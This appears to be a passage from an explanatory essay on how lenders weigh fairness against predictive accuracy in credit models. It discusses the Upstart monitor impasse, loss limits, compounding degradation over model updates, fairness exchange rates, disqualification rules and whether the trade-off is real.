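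The estimates are probably too pessimistic about the alternatives, though. The monitor had to assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, so it counted any disagreement as an error by the alternative. But when the monitor checked all three models against loans from 2017 and early 2018, each predicted more defaults than occurred, and Model 4 overpredicted the least. If some of the extra borrowers were safer than the existing model predicted, lending to them would be more profitable than the table shows.

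Model 2 also looked better when the monitor considered only defaults. The monitor used the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted defaulters who did default with the share of actual defaulters that the model identified. Model 2 and the existing model had nearly the same score at every level of risk. Much of Model 2's extra error may therefore have come from predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but doesn't harm a borrower. Model 4 wrongly labelled fewer repayers as likely defaulters but missed more actual defaulters.

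Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished this work, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. It said it would probably have recommended it, and asked Upstart to apply the same method to future versions.

### The impasse

Upstart refused to adopt the uncertainty interval, arguing that the method was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. A bank might be able to tolerate a drop in accuracy, but Upstart sells predictions to banks and investors, who could take their money elsewhere if its loans performed badly. Nat Hoopes, the company's head of public policy, told American Banker that bank regulators had given no sign of accepting less accurate predictions of default, and pointed to the subprime mortgage crisis as a warning.

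The monitor's main concern was that a stricter standard would make the search pointless. Developers choose the existing model because it does well on a particular measure, so a fairer model will usually do slightly worse on it. If even a tiny drop disqualifies a fairer model, the lender will rarely adopt one. In its final report in March 2024, Relman Colfax warned that elaborate testing could become "window-dressing". Stephen Hayes, who led the firm's team, argued that models' accuracy changes so much in use that lenders are "probably kidding" themselves if they think half a percentage point decides whether they make a profit.

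Upstart was right that the interval could admit a model that was clearly less accurate, and the monitor was right that a clear difference might not matter. They could have measured the difference as Upstart did and compared it with a margin based on business effects. One possible starting point was Upstart's one-point threshold for updates, since the company was willing to give up smaller improvements to avoid the cost of changing models. By the estimate above, one point was worth about 0.8% of funders' profit. That margin would still have excluded Model 2, so the monitor would have needed a reason for a larger one.

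Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio was below 90%. It also developed its own search method but, because of the cost, planned to use it only for ratios below 80%. Hoopes said in a joint statement, reproduced in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), that the company's measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's, but the monitor had not checked this claim. Upstart also proposed a programme of lower interest rates for disadvantaged applicants, in which the monitor and the two advocacy groups decided not to take part.

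The Upstart case suggests that lenders cannot easily say how much loss they would tolerate. Upstart knew its costs and measured its error carefully, but it would not accept any loss that its test could reliably detect. It also had an incentive to name a low figure. Under Model 2, Upstart could have expected more fees while its partners earned less, so a loss that was acceptable to Upstart might not have been acceptable to them.

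### Other ways to set the limit

Other lenders have the same difficulty. Participants interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that firms nearly always set the limit case by case, through negotiation between the people responsible for model performance and those responsible for fair lending. One participant said that some modellers treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another described modellers with an existing model at a KS of 0.50 who would reject alternatives at 0.49, 0.48 or 0.40 because none reached 0.50.

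Lenders could apply several less strict rules to those three alternatives. The earlier model in the last row is invented.

| Rule | KS required | Alternatives accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No drop | At least 0.50 | None |
| Drop of up to 2.5% | At least 0.4875 | 0.49 |
| Drop of up to 5% | At least 0.475 | 0.49 and 0.48 |
| Better than an earlier model with a KS of 0.39 | Above 0.39 | All three |

A fixed percentage limit is easy to apply, and a lender can choose it before seeing any alternatives. But the effect of a 5% drop in KS on profit or defaults varies by lender. It might be small for a lender that charges high interest rates and serious for one with thin margins.

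It is easier to defend a limit equal to the drop that would lead a lender to rebuild its model, which one participant in *The Fair Lending Model* put at 2.5% or 5%. But gradual deterioration is not quite the same as an immediate loss, because a lender may tolerate it partly to avoid the expense of rebuilding. If an alternative starts with a KS of 0.475 and then deteriorates by another 5%, its KS will be about 0.451, almost 10% below the original 0.50. A lender using this rule should therefore decide whether the limit covers only the initial loss or the total.

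*Algorithmic UDAP* reports that some institutions accept an alternative if it still outperforms an earlier version of their model. The lender has already run its business with the earlier model, so it can't easily claim that a better one would be unworkable. But competitors may have improved since then. The allowed loss also depends on how much the last upgrade improved accuracy, so it could be large or almost zero.

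Profit is closer to what the lender cares about. According to *The Fair Lending Model*, some firms already convert differences in performance into dollars lost. If Upstart's partners had been willing to give up 5% of their expected profit, the estimates above imply a limit of about 6.4 points, and Model 2 would have qualified. A 2% limit, or about 2.6 points, would have ruled it out. However, the loss in profit is hard to estimate because the lender has no repayment records for loans that only the alternative would approve.

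A limit on defaults has the same problem but is easier to check later, since the lender can count the defaults. It leaves out early repayment, so it would have favoured Model 2. That may be reasonable for a bank that keeps the loans it makes, but less so for Upstart, whose investors care about both defaults and early repayment.

A lender should probably decide how much lost profit or how many extra defaults it can accept, convert that into a margin on its usual error measure, and compare the margin with the deterioration it tolerates before rebuilding a model. It should do this before seeing the alternative models, so that it can't choose a margin to exclude a particular one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* also recommends fixing the margin in advance and basing it on a practical requirement instead of a round number.

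Some participants in *The Fair Lending Model* wanted a regulator to set the limit on performance loss. A common limit would end many internal arguments, but it would suit some lenders badly, and several experts told American Banker that lenders would try to game it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is unlikely to set one now that it has removed disparate impact from its lending rules.

### What happens after several updates

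A small tolerance can lead to a large increase in loss if a lender uses it repeatedly. Suppose a lender allows a 2% increase in loss each time it updates its model, and measures the increase from the model it is replacing. After five updates the loss could be 10.4% higher than at the start (1.02⁵ = 1.104), and after ten, 21.9% higher, although every update met the limit. With the monitor's 10-point interval, ten updates could add 100 points.

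Medical researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when they test each new drug only against the latest approved one and accept it if it is not much worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick people the software identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), and allowed either to fall by up to five percentage points if the other improved.

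In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Every update looked acceptable, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points worse. When the researchers compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures were significantly worse by the end. They prevented this by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version.

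Comparing new models only with the original would not be enough. In another simulation, the proposed models first improved steadily and then alternated between getting worse and better. The policy that used only the original as its benchmark performed worst, because it accepted large losses as long as the new model was about as good as the original.

A lender that searches for the smallest disparity is especially likely to have this problem, because the search tends to use the whole tolerance each time. The lender can avoid it by measuring every loss against the most accurate model it has found so far, retrained on current data so that economic changes don't distort the comparison. The total loss allowed then stays at 2%, however many updates the lender makes.

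Allowing a large performance loss also creates a risk that the lender will reverse the change at its next update. Suppose Upstart had adopted a fairer model with six points of extra error and then gone back to its usual rule for updates, which favours any model that is significantly more accurate and at least one point better. The old model would meet both requirements, so Upstart could switch back to it. To keep the smaller disparity, a lender has to repeat the search for alternatives whenever it updates its model.

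## Would it be better to state an exchange rate?

Upstart and its monitor argued about the largest loss of accuracy to allow. They could instead have asked how much accuracy a given reduction in disparity was worth. To answer that, a lender has to put a value on reducing disparity, but it can then pick the model with the best combined score for performance and fairness, without a fixed limit on either.

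### The consequentialist objection to limits

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) argues that designers should judge an algorithm by its consequences, not by whether it satisfies a formal definition of fairness. The paper simulates a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. The admissions committee wants well-prepared students and more students from a disadvantaged group, but its members disagree about how to balance these aims. One formal definition requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each race would have graduated if admitted. For every policy that meets this requirement, the college has another that would admit a better-prepared class with more disadvantaged students. The same is true of four other definitions. The simulation requires exact equality, but the paper says that the spirit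 of its criticism also applies to limits that allow a small gap.

This is a good argument against constraining a quantity that nobody values for its own sake, but a weaker one against limits in general. If the committee sets a minimum number of disadvantaged students and then admits the best-prepared class it can, it ends up on the frontier. Minimising disparity within a loss limit also goes wrong if the lender picks the wrong disparity. A lender that cares about profit and the number of loans to Black applicants could do worse on both by minimising the gap in average scores.

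Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, show how to put the consequences into a formula. Their example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that wants to offer clients free rides to court. With a budget of about $80,000, the policy that prevents the most missed court dates would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues would choose the policy that maximises

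value of outcomes − λ × disparity,

where λ is the exchange rate. They suggest showing policymakers pairs of possible results and working out λ from their choices. They also keep the budget as a hard limit. A lender could similarly cap defaults at the level that would threaten its solvency and use an exchange rate below the cap.

### Three exchange rates for the five models

For the menu of five models, the exchange rate can be the number of extra defaults per 10,000 loans that the lender would accept to narrow the gap by one point. The lender multiplies each model's gap by this number, adds the model's defaults per 10,000 loans, and picks the model with the lowest total.

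| Model | Defaults | Gap (points) | Total at a rate of 5 | Total at 15 | Total at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 12 | 260 | 380 | 560 |
| B | 210 | 8 | 250 | 330 | 450 |
| C | 230 | 5 | 255 | 305 | 380 |
| D | 280 | 3 | 295 | 325 | 370 |
| E | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The lender picks B at a rate of 5, C at 15 and D at 30. It picks C at any rate between about 7 and 25, so it needs only a rough idea of what a smaller gap is worth.

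Small mistakes in the stated rate also do little harm. If the lender's true rate is 24 but it states 26, it picks D instead of C, and by its own values D is worse by the equivalent of only two defaults. By contrast, a slightly tighter gap limit can force the same switch from C to D on a lender that values it far less.

The rate is still hard to state. If a good loan earns 1 and a bad loan costs 6, each extra default reduces profit by 7, so a rate of 15 means giving up 105, or about 1.3% of model C's profit, for each one-point fall in the score gap. A lender may know exactly how much money that is and still have no idea whether the smaller gap is worth it.

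The rate also doesn't have to be constant, since a lender might care more about narrowing a gap from 12 points to 11 than from 1 to 0. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that any trade-off between fairness and accuracy must be a weighted sum of utilities. But the utility of a gap doesn't have to be proportional to its size, so the rate can still change along the frontier.

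Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, think consequentialism is a good basis for criticising fairness definitions but may not give a practical way to choose. The consequences are uncertain, people value them differently, and somebody has to decide how to add up those values.

### Working out the rate from comparisons

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020) observe in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* that people are often inaccurate when they state preferences as absolute numbers, and therefore ask people which of two models they prefer. On the menu, two such questions are enough. A lender that prefers C to B has a rate of at least 6.7, and one that also prefers C to D has a rate of at most 25.

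The full method assumes that the person is minimising

(1 − λ) × cost of errors + λ × unfairness,

where both terms can contain several kinds of error with different weights. It begins with pairs of models that treat all groups alike, so that only the cost of errors can affect the choice. It then uses pairs in which one group gets the same prediction for everybody, which reveals how much each kind of gap matters. Finally, it finds λ by binary search, using each answer to narrow the range of possible values.

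In simulations with 100 randomly generated sets of preferences for each combination of groups and outcomes, the method recovered the preferences closely, but the simulated respondents always answered consistently. By Hiranandani and colleagues' formula, the method would need several hundred comparisons at the precision they used, even with two groups and two outcomes. A credit committee is unlikely to answer that many questions, although it could accept a less precise result from far fewer.

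Some evidence suggests that real people can answer such questions. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) reports a pilot in which ten people compared classifiers that differed in how often they were right about positive and negative cases. One person's answers implied that a correct positive was worth seven times as much as a correct negative, and another's implied about twice as much. For nine of the ten, the estimated weights predicted more than 85% of their answers to 15 new comparisons. The pilot had no baseline to compare this with, and it covered only types of error, not fairness. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) describes an interface for a similar exercise on cancer diagnosis. The interface first checks whether people understand the charts.

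### What the public chooses

Several surveys have asked the public about fairness. In one, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans how to allocate free rides to court in an imaginary place where half the residents were Black and Black residents lived further from the courthouse. Most respondents were willing to let more people miss court so that more rides went to Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave Black clients about half the rides, but opinions within each party varied widely.

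Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues ran a larger survey in 2023, with 1,532 Democrats and Republicans, and reported it in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*. It concerned GetCalFresh, a service that helps Californians apply for food assistance and advertises online. Advertisements cost more per applicant in Spanish than in English, so reaching more Spanish speakers means reaching fewer people overall. Respondents learned that 23% of poor adults in San Diego County mainly speak Spanish. They then compared six ways of spending the budget, in all 15 possible pairs.

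| Cost of one Spanish-speaking applicant | Democrats who preferred the most applicants overall | Republicans who did |
|---|---|---|
| Same as three English speakers | 26% | 46% |
| Same as six English speakers | 27% | 48% |

Most people in both parties therefore gave up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers. But they don't seem to have applied a constant exchange rate. People should have been less willing to make this trade when each additional Spanish speaker meant losing more applicants, yet there was no significant difference between the two versions. Many respondents also chose options in the middle of the range, whereas someone who placed a fixed value on each applicant would always choose an option at one end.

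Respondents gave a different answer again when asked directly about the exchange rate. Most said they would rather recruit several English speakers (three or six, depending on the version) than one Spanish speaker. Some of this conflict may come from the wording. In the six-for-one version, moving the whole budget from English to Spanish advertisements lost 29 English speakers and gained 10 Spanish speakers, which is about three for one.

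The respondents may have been aiming for a fair share instead of weighing trade-offs. Among Democrats, the option nearest to 23% won the most comparisons in both versions. GetCalFresh later moved its advertising budget roughly in line with that figure.

In lending, the public may care more about accuracy than about bias. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) asked people to choose among four combinations of bias and inaccuracy. They favoured high bias with no inaccuracy in scenarios about prison, mortgages and insurance, and had no clear favourite in one about jobs. They weren't indifferent to bias, because when the choice was between bias and privacy, they favoured no bias in the prison and job scenarios. However, "high" and "slight" bias are not numbers, and no real mortgage model is free of errors, so a lender can't derive an exchange rate from these answers.

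A lender would also have to choose which fairness measure the exchange rate applies to, and would need a separate rate for each measure if it chose several. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without AI training discussed a credit-rating model. They had no overall favourite measure, and when they negotiated in groups of six, they typically compromised by combining several.

None of these studies asked the same people to state both a tolerable loss and a tolerable gap, so none directly tests the claim that the loss is easier to state. If anything, the GetCalFresh results suggest that a gap is easy to judge when it has an obvious benchmark, such as a group's share of the population. Average risk scores have no such benchmark when default rates differ. The respondents were also members of the public, who generally judge such matters by intuition rather than by explicit trade-offs, according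 to *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (Meier, 2023). Credit managers might answer differently. A better test would be to ask them for both limits, show them the frontier, and record which limit they wanted to change.

### Disqualifying a model

Rothblum and Yona, in *Consider the Alternatives*, propose a compromise between a limit and an exchange rate. An alternative disqualifies the existing model if it reduces disparity by more than it increases loss, after a conversion that puts the two on the same scale:

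reduction in disparity > γ × converted extra loss.

With γ = 1, fairness and accuracy count equally. A lower γ gives accuracy less weight and makes it easier to disqualify a model.

Converting the extra loss at any fixed rate would disqualify the most accurate model, because removing the first few points of gap adds almost no squared loss. Rothblum and Yona instead choose a conversion under which the most accurate model just avoids disqualification at γ = 1. In the example with two featureless groups, an extra loss of e can reduce the gap by at most 2√e, so the converted loss would be 2√e. An extra loss of 0.0025 then converts to 0.10. An alternative that cuts the gap from 20 points to 10 with that extra loss disqualifies the original at γ = 0.5, but not at γ = 1, where the converted loss equals the reduction in the gap.

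For plain accuracy, where each prediction is either right or wrong, they found that no reasonable conversion works, because a tiny gain in accuracy can come with an unlimited loss of fairness.

Yona's explanation of the work, *Navigating fairness-accuracy tradeoffs via disqualification*, gives an example from the Adult census data. One model has a squared loss of 0.149 and a gap of 0.11 between men and women. A second has a loss of 0.150 and a gap of 0.051. Under the proposed conversion, the second model is preferable only if fairness is 20 times as important as accuracy. (Rothblum and Yona's own summary gives the second gap as 0.0051, so one of the two figures must be a typing error.)

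That result is surprising, because the second model roughly halves the gap and increases the loss by only 0.7%, so a lender with a 1% tolerance would choose it. The result depends heavily on the conversion, and a lender who can't say what a gap of 0.05 is worth will probably find it no easier to say whether fairness is 20 times as important as accuracy. The rule is more useful for challenging a lender that has already stated its priorities. If the lender claims to give fairness and accuracy equal weight, it has to replace any model that fails at γ = 1.

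### A disparity budget that grows with performance

Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, would let regulators allow a larger disparity when a model performs better overall. Their rule for lenders is

a × approval gap + b × accuracy gap ≤ A + k × performance.

The approval gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups in the share of good applicants approved, plus the difference in the share of future defaulters rejected. Performance is the sum of those two shares, calculated across all applicants. The regulator chooses the weights a, b and k, and the starting allowance A. It could set A so that lenders who already comply would still comply.

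They include the accuracy gap because a lender can equalise approval rates in a bad way. Their example is a lender that has no credit history for many applicants in one group and decides by flipping a weighted coin.

For example, a lender might have two groups of 1,000 applicants each, with 900 good applicants in the comparison group and 800 in the protected group. It approves 90% of the good applicants and 20% of the future defaulters in the comparison group, which is 83% of that group overall. In the protected group, it can either approve 83% of applicants at random or collect better data and screen them as accurately as the comparison group.

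| | Coin flip | Better data |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group's approval rate | 83% | 76% |
| Good applicants approved in that group | 664 | 720 |
| Future defaulters approved in that group | 166 | 40 |
| Approval gap | 0 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.70 | 0 |
| Performance | 1.25 | 1.70 |

The coin flip closes the approval gap, but it rejects 56 more good applicants from the protected group and gives loans to 126 more people who will default. With a = b = 1, A = 0 and k = 0.1, the coin flip fails the test (0.70 > 0.125) and the model with better data passes (0.07 < 0.17).

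The budget therefore catches a problem that a test of approval rates would miss. But it still requires an exchange rate, which is k. At k = 0.1, a lender that raises its performance by 0.1 is allowed to increase its approval gap by one percentage point. The regulator also has to choose several numbers instead of one, and a lender already within its budget has no reason to reduce its disparity further.

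The regulator would also have to estimate which rejected applicants would have repaid. One method Caro and Nelson suggest is to look at how those applicants repaid loans from competitors. This would give competitors a reason to lend to applicants whom the first lender had wrongly rejected.

### Who bears the loss?

A limit on average loss can allow a large increase in a small group's loss. If the protected group makes up 10% of applicants and both groups start with the same loss, the lender could increase the protected group's loss by 20% and still meet a 2% limit on the increase in average loss.

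Yona points out that a lender can also reduce the measured gap between two groups' defaulters to zero either by predicting perfectly or by changing every score in one group by the same amount. People may care which method the lender uses. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated "affirmative" algorithms, which favour disadvantaged groups, as less fair than an unadjusted one, but rated "fair" algorithms above both.

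The obvious remedy is to limit the loss in each group as well as on average. This can leave the gap only slightly larger. For the two featureless groups with default rates of 30% and 10%, a 2% limit on average loss lets the lender reduce the gap from 20 points to 9.0, but it raises the loss by 3.3% in the group with fewer defaults and by 1.4% in the other. If the lender applies the 2% limit to each group separately, it can still reduce the gap to 9.3 points.

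The monitor at Upstart used a similar condition, and the per-person limits of Zafar and colleagues go further. But a lender can't enforce a tight limit on a group that is too small to measure accurately.

Group limits also don't distinguish between kinds of error. In the example, the adjusted scores overstate the risk of the group with fewer defaults and understate that of the other. Squared loss treats these errors alike, but overstating risk can deny someone a loan, while understating it can lead to a loan the borrower can't repay. A lender worried about the first problem should limit the share of applicants who would repay that it rejects in each group.

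Another possible objective is to improve the position of the worse-off group instead of minimising the gap. Wilms and Heitz include this goal in their analysis of the frontier, along with giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups and bringing every group up to a minimum standard. Closing the gap only by making the better-off group worse off would not advance any of these goals.

### Is there a trade-off at all?

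In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) denies that fairness and accuracy conflict in general. He argues that a model's accuracy is only how well it predicts what its designers chose to measure, which is usually a stand-in for what they want to know. For example, a tool for predicting reoffending learns from arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest Black offenders, an accurate prediction of arrest overstates the risk that Black defendants will reoffend.

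Suppose 20% of people in each of two equal groups reoffend, but the police arrest all the reoffenders in one group and only half of those in the other. The recorded rates are then 20% and 10%.

| Scores for the two groups | Gap (points) | Squared loss measured on arrests | Squared loss measured on reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.10 | 10 | 0.1250 | 0.1650 |
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1625 |
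| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.1300 | 0.1600 |

Giving everyone the same score improves accuracy, although it appears to reduce it. If the designers tolerated a loss of accuracy of only 1%, they would reject both of the fairer models, including the one that is exactly right. An exchange rate would have the same problem, because they would be weighing fairness against a loss of accuracy that doesn't exist.

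Koenecke and colleagues describe an algorithm used in health care that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Because Black patients had less access to care, their costs were lower than those of equally sick white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower priority. Predicting illness instead of cost could make such a system fairer and better at finding the patients who need extra care.

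Better data can have the same effect. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that among people with a COMPAS score of seven in Broward County, about 55% of women reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. A court that took this into account could detain fewer people, especially women, without reducing public safety. In lending, using sex this way could be illegal, but a lender could collect other information about applicants with thin credit histories. Caro and Nelson cite evidence that credit scores are noisier for racial and ethnic minorities, so such data may help those groups most.

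But Cofone goes too far when he argues that fairness can't conflict with accuracy if fairness is defined in terms of error rates. Equalising error rates can require a lender to make more errors overall, and it reduced profit in Hardt, Price and Srebro's analysis of US credit scores. Default also measures what a lender wants to know more directly than arrest measures reoffending, though default can still reflect past discrimination, for example in the jobs or interest rates borrowers were offered.

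A lender should therefore check its target and its data before it sets a loss limit or an exchange rate. Doing so may shrink the trade-off, but how much depends on the measure of disparity. Better data can reduce the two balance gaps, which disappear when predictions are perfect. It can't by itself close the gap in average scores if the groups actually default at different rates.
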